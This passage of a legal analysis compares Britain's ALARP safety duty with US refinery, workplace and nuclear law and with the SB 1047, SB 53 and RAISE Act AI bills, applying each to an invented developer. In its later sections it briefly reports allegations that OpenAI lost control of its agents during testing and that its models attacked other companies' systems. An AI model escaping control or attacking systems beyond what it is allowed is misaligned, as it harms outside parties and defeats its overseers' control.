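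Hopkins conceded that there was little evidence on whether safety cases work. A study commissioned by HSE found no direct evidence that safety cases for major onshore sites had reduced the risk of major accidents, and none was expected, because such accidents are too rare. Hopkins relied instead on managers and workers at hazardous sites, who mostly thought that safety cases had been very successful. That is weaker evidence, because people who have spent years on a system have reasons to think well of it.

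The same lack of data made adoption in Washington harder. The White House reviews major federal regulations and expects agencies to show, preferably in numbers, that the benefits exceed the costs. Hopkins thought this was almost impossible to show for a system meant to prevent rare disasters. Congress was divided, and oil companies would oppose any bill. By 2015, Hopkins was writing of the "virtual impossibility" of getting an ALARP duty through Congress and wondering whether the offshore regulator could adopt one as a rule instead.

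These obstacles do not explain why the state AI bills left out ALARP. The White House does not review state legislation, and California's legislature passed SB 1047 despite strong industry opposition. ALARP also came closest to US adoption at the state level.

### The Chevron refinery fire

On August 6, 2012, a badly corroded pipe burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. A cloud of vapor engulfed 19 employees, who narrowly escaped serious injury. The vapor then caught fire, and about 15,000 local people sought medical treatment in the following weeks. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot issue rules or fines, examined why the state's regulations had not prevented the fire.

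Staff at the U.S. Chemical Safety Board wanted California to adopt the British approach. Their draft report, announced in the board's *In Wake of Chevron 2012 Pipe Rupture and Fire in Bay Area* (2013), criticized the existing rules as a reactive patchwork. According to ISHN's *CSB to vote on “safety case” plan for Calif. refinery industry* (2014), the draft asked the state to plan a new system based on the safety cases used in Britain, Australia and Norway.

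In January 2014, a divided board declined to approve the draft. Rogers (2014), in *Richmond*, reported that the members disagreed about whether to recommend the safety case, and that one member, Beth Rosenberg, said the aim was to make the report stronger. Staff and board members then traveled to Britain to study its system.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board unanimously approved a revised report that November. *CSB Releases Board Approved Regulatory Report on Chevron Refinery Fire* (2014) explains that the board's investigators had found no federal or California rule requiring refineries to reduce risk to a specific target such as ALARP. In its final recommendation, reproduced in its *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, the board no longer asked for a safety-case system by name. It asked California to require refineries to analyze their hazards and reduce the risks to "as low as reasonably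 practicable (ALARP) or similar". Competent officials would review each analysis, and the public would receive a summary.

California's refinery safety rule is worded differently from the ALARP duty. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, in force since October 2017, requires a team at each refinery to recommend ways to eliminate hazards "to the greatest extent feasible", for instance by replacing a toxic chemical with a harmless one. The team must then recommend ways to reduce the remaining hazards to the same extent by redesigning the process, such as by running it at a lower pressure. Alarms, shut-off devices and written procedures come last. The team must also consider safeguards that other refineries have used successfully, which resembles the British reliance on good practice.

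The rule defines "feasible" as capable of being done successfully within a reasonable time, taking into account economic, safety, technological and other factors. Cost is therefore relevant, but the definition does not specify how far it must exceed the benefit before a refinery can refuse a measure. The gross disproportion test is meant to set that threshold, though it does so imprecisely.

In July 2021, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board accepted the rule as an adequate alternative to its recommendation, though it acknowledged that California had not done everything the board asked. For example, officials could request a refinery's hazard analysis but did not have to review it.

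Even this rule led to years of litigation. The Western States Petroleum Association, an oil industry group, filed two lawsuits in 2019. It argued that the rule was unnecessary, unclear and inconsistent with state law, and that its provisions on employee participation conflicted with federal labor law. Regulators settled in 2024 by agreeing to propose amendments, which the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) describes. The amendments would give teams more discretion to choose the safeguards they consider most effective, but would require written reasons for any safeguard they analyze and do not recommend.

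The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board presents the changes as clarifications. Inside Climate News' *‘Secret Deal’ in California Would Weaken Regulations for Oil Refineries* reported that the changes would give managers more leeway and that unions and community groups had no part in the negotiations. The state held a public hearing in January 2026.

The episode shows that a duty much like ALARP can become law in California. But the rule followed a fire that sent thousands of people to doctors, and it governs an industry with decades of published engineering standards. There is no sign that anyone working on SB 1047 used the rule as a model.

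### Strict duties in American workplaces

In one respect, American law can require more than ALARP. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires OSHA to set limits on toxic substances that protect workers' health "to the extent feasible". In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), the textile industry challenged a limit on cotton dust, which causes a serious lung disease, arguing that OSHA had to show a reasonable relationship between costs and benefits. The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that "feasible" means capable of being done, reasoning that Congress had already put workers' health ahead of every consideration except whether protection was achievable.

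The Court rejected a cost-benefit reading of the act for health standards three decades before Steinzor described the act that way. Suppose a precaution costs an industry $300 million a year and prevents $20 million of harm. Its cost is 15 times its benefit, which exceeds the highest multiplier British regulators have suggested. OSHA could still require it in a health standard if the technology existed and the industry could afford it.

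However, the agency must first show that the risk is significant. In the 1980 decision on benzene, a chemical that causes leukemia, the Supreme Court overturned a limit of one part per million because OSHA had not shown that existing exposure posed a significant risk. OSHA lowered the limit only seven years later, after new research had found a large excess risk of leukemia. A British employer, by contrast, has to reduce such risks even before any agency has set a limit.

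Where OSHA has no specific rule, it also enforces a general duty on employers to remove any recognized hazard that is killing or seriously injuring their workers, or is "likely to" do so. Hopkins argued that this duty is almost useless against major accidents. A refinery has several layers of protection, so removing one, such as an automatic cut-out, may raise the chance of an explosion without making it likely. Under ALARP, a regulator would only have to show that the cut-out was good practice.

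Hopkins's reading is stricter than that of American tribunals, which have generally asked whether an accident, if it happened, would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. An explosion clearly would. The burden of proof is a more important difference between American and British law. Since *National Realty & Construction v. OSHRC* (1973), the US government has had to identify a feasible measure that would have eliminated or materially reduced the hazard. In Britain, section 40 of the 1974 Act requires the employer to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

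### The nuclear standard

Nuclear regulation contains the phrase closest to ALARP. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long required its licensees to obey fixed limits on radiation doses and also to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Its regulations define this as making every reasonable effort to stay as far below the limits as is practical, considering the state of technology, the cost of improvements and the benefits to the public.

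ALARA is worded like ALARP but does not include gross disproportion. Under the commission's 1975 rule for routine releases from reactors, a plant had to install further equipment if it would reduce the surrounding population's exposure for $1,000 or less per person-rem, a unit that adds up the doses received by everyone affected. This is ordinary cost-benefit balancing at a price chosen by the regulator. It works because engineers can measure radiation and estimate how much a filter will remove, but AI developers have no comparable unit for the risk of a catastrophe.

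American courts have also been reluctant to let juries apply the standard. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, local residents sued the plant's operators. In 1995 a federal appeals court held that the fixed dose limits, rather than ALARA, determined whether the operators had met their duty of care. The judges reasoned that otherwise a jury would decide after the event how much radiation was permissible and whether a plant's safety procedures were adequate.

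ALARA is also under political pressure. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the commission to reconsider it.

These examples show that Americans do impose strict safety duties on industry, so unwillingness to impose them does not explain ALARP's absence. They usually impose them through a specialized agency that judges the evidence and writes a rule. Under ALARP, the company makes the judgment first and defends it later.

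### Uncertain risks

One possible explanation for why the AI bills did not adopt ALARP is that it requires risk estimates that nobody can make for AI. Critics of SB 1047, including Anthropic and two members of Congress, complained that the science was immature.

But this complaint about uncertainty applies equally to reasonable care, which also involves comparing the likelihood of harm with the burden of preventing it. The California legislature adopted reasonable care anyway, so uncertainty cannot explain why it chose that standard over ALARP.

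British regulators have also developed ways of handling poor estimates. HSE does not accept cost-benefit analysis as the only argument for leaving out a precaution. Companies should also check whether the answer changes when they vary their assumptions, especially if they are using the analysis to avoid doing more. In the earlier example, a $30 million safeguard might bring a benefit of anywhere from $2 million to $200 million. The cost is 15 times the lowest estimate of the benefit but less than a sixth of the highest, so the company could not use these figures to justify omitting the safeguard. For offshore installations, HSE also suggested that companies might need a multiplier above six for very novel designs.

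A bigger difficulty is that the AI industry has little established good practice. Oil companies had a large body of engineering codes, so Hopkins could say that ALARP mostly means following good practice. The AI industry has only a handful of leading companies, and their safety frameworks differ and are only a few years old. A court applying ALARP to them would have to do more of the balancing itself, with little information. This is a good argument against adopting the duty too early, but there is no evidence that any legislator considered it.

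Uncertainty was a bigger factor in SB 53. The experts Newsom appointed after his veto wanted developers to disclose information so that later rules could rest on better evidence. This helps explain why SB 53 sets no limit on risk, either through the British ALARP duty or through an American standard such as reasonable care.

### The missing regulator

HSE can apply ALARP because it employs specialists who know good practice. California has no equivalent agency for AI. Developers there report to the state's emergency services agency, and the attorney general handles enforcement.

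However, the early drafts of SB 1047 did not use ALARP even though they would have created a specialist office, the Frontier Model Division, with power to issue guidance. The California legislature removed the office from the bill in the same August amendments that introduced reasonable care. The lack of a regulator was thus partly a choice made during the negotiations, and it cannot explain the wording of the earlier drafts.

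An ALARP duty does not strictly need a specialist regulator either, because ordinary judges decided *Edwards v National Coal Board*, the leading British case. But without a regulator, ALARP would lose much of the leverage that Hopkins valued. A company's own assessment might go unchallenged until after a disaster, as happened with the Nimrod. The lack of a regulator therefore does more to suggest that an American ALARP duty would work badly than to explain why nobody proposed one.

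New York's new AI office can make rules, and the proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would add licensed examiners. With both, New York could apply an ALARP duty more easily than California could have in 2024.

### Familiar words

There is more evidence that legislators preferred terms from tort law. When SB 1047's sponsors replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" in August 2024, Calvin, writing for one of them, defended reasonable care as the most common standard in tort law. Supporters could tell worried developers that the bill mostly repeated a duty they already had, whereas a gross disproportion test would have required developers to spend more on safety than ordinary negligence law does.

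New York's choice of "unreasonable risk" fits the same pattern. The phrase appears in the Restatements and several federal statutes, so a New York judge would have had precedents to consult. But the bill's sponsors said little publicly about the ban, so we can only infer why they chose the phrase.

The familiarity of reasonable care cannot be the only reason American bills did not adopt the ALARP duty. The first draft of SB 1047 relied on a "positive safety determination", a concept with no history in tort law, so its drafters were evidently willing to invent a standard. They turned to reasonable care after opponents had attacked the standards they invented for six months.

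### Making developers prove their case

Those attacks mostly claimed that SB 1047 would force developers to prove that their models were safe, which it did not. An ALARP duty with the British burden of proof would have given opponents a better argument, because a developer accused of a violation would have had to prove that no further precaution was reasonably practicable. Even then, the developer would not have had to prove that its model was safe.

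Some evidence suggests that the California legislature was unwilling to go as far as ALARP. An Assembly committee quoted TechEquity's principle that developers should bear the burden of proof but did not write it into SB 1047, and later amendments made compliance easier for developers.

A legislature could still adopt the gross disproportion test without changing the burden of proof. The attorney general would then have to show that a precaution was available and that its cost was not grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Resistance to reversing the burden therefore explains why American bills did not adopt the full British system, but not why they left out this test, its most distinctive part.

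California sometimes reverses the burden of proof. In some whistleblower disputes under SB 53, the developer must prove that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The usual justification is that the employer knows its own reasons best. That argument applies at least as well to a developer's decision to leave out a safeguard, and it resembles the one British ministers gave for section 40. The British rule applies in criminal trials, where American defendants have strong constitutional protections. Those protections would have been less of an obstacle for the AI bills, which relied on civil penalties.

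### Industry opposition

Industry opposition is the explanation best supported by the record for the general direction of the bills. Between February and August 2024, SB 1047 lost its specialist regulator, its requirement of reasonable assurance and most of its penalties for violations that had not yet caused harm. SB 53 lost its audits and its $10 million maximum penalty in September 2025, which Winshell attributed to lobbying. In New York, Hochul replaced the ban on unreasonable risk with California's text after technology investors campaigned against the bill.

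The companies and trade groups that opposed SB 1047 called even reasonable care too vague, and ALARP is both stricter and less familiar to American courts. The oil industry also called California's refinery rule too vague, and obtained a promise of amendments. No company is known to have lobbied against ALARP itself, since none of the bills proposed it, but a sponsor who knew about the British duty would have had good reason to expect to lose votes by proposing it.

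Lobbying explains only part of the outcome. Newsom did not object to reasonable care when he vetoed SB 1047, and SB 53's move toward disclosure also followed his experts' advice. The record best supports a combination of two explanations. SB 1047's sponsors chose reasonable care in August 2024 because courts already knew the standard and opponents would find it harder to attack. By the end of 2025, political opposition and the preference for gathering evidence had removed limits on risk from the laws, which therefore no longer contained a duty of care that ALARP could replace.

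## One model release tested against each standard

Suppose that Larkfield, an invented company, has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and $200 million of computing power. It had $2 billion in revenue last year and has customers in California and New York, so it is covered by SB 1047, SB 53 and both versions of the RAISE Act. Suppose also that all four are in force, along with an American copy of the British ALARP duty.

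In Larkfield's tests, the model without safeguards gives expert-level help with making a dangerous pathogen, including steps that no book, website or smaller model explains. The company's existing safeguards stop 95 of every 100 such requests. Adding one more safeguard would raise that to 97, but no rival uses it. As in the earlier example, the extra safeguard would cost $30 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster from 0.5% to 0.3%, averting $20 million a year in expected losses. Here the disaster is an attack that kills hundreds of people.

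In its published safety plan, Larkfield promises to use the existing safeguards but not the extra one. The release would produce benefits worth $500 million a year for the company and the public. No real developer would have figures this precise, but they make it possible to compare the standards on the same facts.

### SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act

Under SB 1047, Larkfield would first have judged for itself whether it had taken reasonable care over its safeguards and whether the remaining risk was unreasonable. A court would have reviewed those judgments only if the attorney general sued, and the attorney general would have had to prove the violation.

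Larkfield has a good case that it took reasonable care, because the extra safeguard costs more than it saves and no comparable developer uses it. The attorney general might do better to argue for a cheaper precaution, such as answering advanced virology questions only for vetted laboratories. The plaintiff can choose which precaution to argue about, so proving that one safeguard was too expensive is not enough to show that Larkfield took reasonable care.

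The release ban concerns the whole remaining risk. Without the extra safeguard, the expected loss is

0.005 × $10 billion = $50 million a year,

a tenth of the release's benefits. A court that weighed risk against benefit would probably allow the release. A judge who considered a one-in-200 yearly chance of hundreds of deaths unacceptable at any price would not. The bill did not define "unreasonable", so the text does not settle the matter, although the phrase's history in negligence law favors weighing.

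The attorney general might also have learned about the danger late. Under the bill that the California Legislature passed, Larkfield had to hand over its full safety and security protocol on request, but its statement on the harms the model could cause was not due until 30 days after release. If an employee had warned the attorney general before the release, the state could have asked a court to block it.

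The maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $20 million, 10% of Larkfield's computing cost. The attorney general could have sought it before any harm occurred only if the violation was "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". It is unclear whether "imminent" also describes "threat". If it does not, the attorney general could have called the release itself a threat and sought the penalty at once.

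Under the original RAISE Act, a court would have asked whether Larkfield's safeguards were "appropriate" and whether an unreasonable risk remained. The attorney general would again have had the burden of proof. Because someone other than Larkfield would carry out the feared attack, the harm would have counted only if, among other conditions, different security measures could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it. The extra safeguard would have made that condition easier to prove, though Larkfield would have replied that a measure costing more than it saves is not reasonable.

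Larkfield would probably have won under the New York bill too, but it would have faced a greater financial risk on the day of release, because the state could seek up to $10 million even if the model had caused no harm or imminent danger. The bill gave officials access to the protocol but not expressly to the test results, which Larkfield only had to keep, so the attorney general might have needed a subpoena to find out how dangerous the model was.

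### SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act

Under SB 53, Larkfield may release the model. The main legal question is whether the company followed its own frontier AI framework, and it did.

The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) leaves one doubt about which dangers a framework has to cover, because it defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk but does not define "material". Larkfield could argue that a yearly chance of 0.5% is too small to count, but that argument would be hard to win when its own tests show that its model gives expert-level help with a weapon that could kill hundreds.

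SB 53 would require Larkfield to publish a summary of its risk assessment and the results by the day of release. The public would learn about the pathogen tests, at least in outline, up to a month before SB 1047 would have required Larkfield to report its assessment to the attorney general. A safety employee could also warn the attorney general about a "specific and substantial danger" even if Larkfield had broken no rule, but SB 53 would give the attorney general no power to act on that warning. The state could seek up to $1 million for a missing report, a false statement or a broken promise if it proved the violation, but it could not seek a penalty on the ground that the remaining risk was too high.

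The answer is the same under the amended version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as long as Larkfield has registered and its framework describes its safeguards in detail.

### Negligence law and an ALARP duty

A negligence suit could begin only after the model had injured someone. That person would have to prove to a jury that Larkfield had left out a precaution worth taking. Jurors would see the test results, the cost of the safeguard and what rivals did. On these facts, Larkfield would probably win unless the plaintiff identified a cheaper precaution.

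Under the ALARP duty, Larkfield would almost certainly have to add the extra safeguard before releasing the model. To avoid this, the company would have to prove that the safeguard's cost was grossly disproportionate to its benefit, and a cost one and a half times the benefit is unlikely to be enough for a risk this serious. Even with the safeguard, the risk would be far above the level that HSE once proposed to treat as intolerable for major industrial sites, so an inspector might oppose the release altogether.

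Pointing out that rivals do without the safeguard would help Larkfield less than it would under American law, because HSE does not accept existing practice as enough for a new technology. An inspector who learned of the plan could order Larkfield not to proceed, and a British court could impose an unlimited fine even if nobody had been hurt.

### If Larkfield had promised the safeguard

If Larkfield's safety plan had promised the extra safeguard and the company had released the model without it, the release would no longer comply with SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act. Either state's attorney general would have to prove only that Larkfield broke its promise, not that the safeguard was worth its cost.

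The maximum penalties for one violation in each state add up to $2 million, while the safeguard costs $30 million every year, so a company that considered only the penalties would break the promise. The total could be much larger if each month or each new version of the model counted as a further violation, but it is unclear whether it would. Larkfield could also remove the promise from its framework and publish the change, with its reasons, before the release.

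The two earlier bills would also have made a developer's failure to follow its own protocol a violation in itself. SB 1047 required a developer to ensure that its protocol was "implemented as written", and the original RAISE Act required it to implement its protocol before deploying a model. New York could have sought a penalty of up to $10 million immediately. California could have sought an injunction immediately, but a penalty only if there had been harm or an imminent risk or threat.

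In a negligence suit, the promise would be evidence that Larkfield considered the safeguard worthwhile, though a New York court might give it little weight if the promise went beyond reasonable care. The promise would not change the result under ALARP, because Larkfield already had to install the safeguard.

### If every rival used it

If every rival used the safeguard, Larkfield's position would be much worse under the standards that depend on care. Its protocol would be "inferior" on this point to those of comparable developers, one of the considerations SB 1047 listed for courts. A jury in a negligence case would hear the same comparison. The cost and benefit figures would still favor Larkfield, but jurors might reasonably doubt them, because several competitors paying $30 million a year for a safeguard must either expect it to prevent more than $20 million of harm or have found a cheaper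 way to run it.

Larkfield would probably have to install the safeguard under SB 1047, and a jury could well find it negligent if it did not. The safeguard duty in the original RAISE Act did not mention rivals' practice, but a court would probably have considered that practice in deciding which safeguards were "appropriate". Under ALARP, HSE might recognize the safeguard as good practice, in which case an inspector would hardly need the cost figures.

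SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act would still allow the release, although Larkfield might have to disclose in its framework that it had decided against a practice all its rivals followed.

### If Larkfield kept the model in-house

Now suppose Larkfield uses the model to write software and run experiments instead of selling it. Outside criminals can no longer send it requests, so the 0.5% estimate no longer applies. The remaining dangers are dishonest employees, theft of the model, and the model acting on its own. The extra safeguard would do little to prevent the last two.

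The bans in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would both have applied to this use, so a court could still have asked whether the remaining risk was unreasonable. Both bans excluded training and evaluation. SB 1047 also required reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risks, and that duty had no exception for testing. The original RAISE Act had no similar duty.

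Testing a model can itself be dangerous. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, alleges that the company deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it experiments with its models. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

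SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act allow Larkfield to use the model internally, subject to its framework, which must cover such use. But the public would learn less than from a release, because Larkfield would send the state confidential summaries of its risk assessments instead of publishing a transparency report. Larkfield would need the agreement of New York's office, but not California's, to send the summaries less often than every three months.

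Negligence law and ALARP apply whether or not Larkfield releases the model. The company would owe reasonable care to anyone its internal use foreseeably endangered, and the ALARP duty would protect both its employees and outsiders. But if the model stayed internal, an ALARP inspector would compare different precautions, such as stronger isolation of the model from the internet.

### If Larkfield published the weights

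If Larkfield published the model's weights, people could remove its safeguards and run it on their own computers. The extra safeguard would then be worth little, but so would the existing ones. The existing safeguards let through 5 of every 100 requests, so removing them would let through 20 times as many. If the chance of disaster rose in proportion, it would reach 10% a year, with an expected loss of

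0.10 × $10 billion = $1 billion a year.

That is twice the benefits of the release. The proportional increase is a crude assumption, because some attackers would lack the skill to use the answers and others would have gotten past the safeguards anyway. But on these figures, even a court that weighed benefits generously would probably find the risk unreasonable. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would then have prohibited open publication, while probably still allowing Larkfield to offer the model on its own servers.

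A jury in a negligence case could reach the same conclusion by treating hosted access as the precaution Larkfield should have taken. The victims would have more trouble proving what happened, since Larkfield would have no record of what the attacker asked. Under ALARP, Larkfield would have to prove that the lost benefits of open publication were grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The reduction is worth about $950 million a year and the whole release is worth only $500 million, so Larkfield would fail even under ordinary balancing.

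SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act would still let Larkfield publish the weights unless it had promised not to in its framework. Both require the framework to describe how the company protects unreleased weights from theft, but neither restricts a company's decision to release them.

### If a catastrophe followed

Suppose Larkfield releases the model through its own servers without the extra safeguard, and a year later a terrorist uses it to kill 300 people. The attack does not by itself make Larkfield's earlier decision careless. But victims' families can now bring negligence claims, and California could seek SB 1047's penalties and damages if it proved that a violation had caused the deaths.

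A plaintiff who relied on the missing safeguard would have serious difficulty proving causation. The terrorist's request was among the 5 in every 100 that passed the existing safeguards, and the extra safeguard would have stopped 2 of those 5. On the statistics alone, it had a 40% chance of stopping this request. A plaintiff normally has to show that the precaution would more likely than not have prevented the harm, which means a chance above 50%.

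The families would therefore lose on this evidence even if the jury found that Larkfield should have installed the safeguard. They would need more specific evidence, such as logs showing that the terrorist's request was of a kind the safeguard reliably catches. SB 1047's requirement that developers make harmful actions traceable could have helped preserve such logs. Larkfield would answer that the terrorist would have rephrased a refused request and tried again.

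Prosecutors enforcing the ALARP duty would not have to show that the safeguard would have stopped this attack, because the offence under the British act is exposing people to a risk that the company could reasonably have reduced. The original RAISE Act would also have let the state seek a penalty for the deployment without proving that the missing safeguard caused any deaths.

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act would require Larkfield to report the attack, but neither law would penalize the company for the deaths if it had kept its promises.

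Even a successful negligence suit might leave most of the loss unpaid. Larkfield's annual revenue is a fifth of the $10 billion loss, and insurance might not cover the rest. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's warning to investors in November that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the entire insurance industry to underwrite.

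### Outside judgment before release

None of the four American statutes would require anyone outside Larkfield to approve the remaining risk before the release. SB 1047 came closest, because an auditor would have checked each year whether the company met its duties of care. But the bill did not tie the audit to a release, so the auditor might have examined the safeguards months after customers began using the model.

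張 (2026), in *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*, reports that Hochul has announced a research center at Binghamton University that will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help New York's AI office review developers' frameworks. An unfavorable evaluation would not make a release unlawful under the amended RAISE Act. At a city council hearing in October 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google would not commit to automatically holding back a model that failed independent safety tests.

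An ALARP duty alone would not require Larkfield to get approval in advance either. The legislature would have to add a safety-case requirement to the duty.

Without such a requirement, officials may struggle to get the evidence they need. California Attorney General Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI on September 29, more than two months after the company disclosed the Hugging Face hack (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In the November complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. According to Boone, OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. If Bonta is right, investigating after an incident is a poor substitute for requiring companies to hand over documents beforehand.

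### Punishment before harm

Of the four American statutes, only the original RAISE Act clearly allowed a penalty for an unreasonable risk before the risk caused harm or became imminent. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act also allow penalties before harm occurs, but not for the level of risk itself.

California may also be able to act under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices in general. *Vinyas's Shortform* (2026) summarizes Bonta's claims against OpenAI under that law, including that developing highly capable models without safeguards "commensurate to the level of risk" is unfair. If a court accepted this argument, the attorney general could challenge Larkfield's safeguards even though the company had complied with SB 53, which preserves duties under other laws.

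But OpenAI's models had already attacked other companies' systems, while Larkfield's model has harmed nobody. A judge might be reluctant to use such a broad statute to impose a limit on risk that legislators left out of SB 53. In November 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups sued under the same statute for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, arguing that the companies have no realistic plan for preventing harm from their models. Private plaintiffs must show that they themselves lost money or property, which is difficult when the main danger lies in the future.

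The table applies each standard to the original facts, in which Larkfield releases the model through its own servers and has not promised the extra safeguard.

| Standard | Main question | Outside judgment before release | Who must prove the case | Sanction before harm | May Larkfield release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Did it take reasonable care, and is the remaining risk unreasonable? | No approval; a court could hear a request for an injunction | Attorney general | Injunction; up to $20 million for an imminent risk or threat | Probably |
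| Original RAISE Act | Are the safeguards appropriate, and is the remaining risk unreasonable? | No approval; a court could hear a request for an injunction | Attorney general | Injunction; up to $10 million | Probably |
| SB 53 | Did it follow its framework and report honestly? | None required | Attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Yes |
| Amended RAISE Act | Did it follow a detailed framework and report honestly? | None required | Attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Yes |
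| Negligence law | Did it omit a precaution worth taking? | None | Injured person | No damages | Probably, though a jury decides only after harm |
| ALARP duty | Is the safeguard's cost grossly disproportionate to its benefit? | Inspectors may intervene; approval only under a safety-case rule | Larkfield | Order to stop; unlimited fine in Britain | Almost certainly not |
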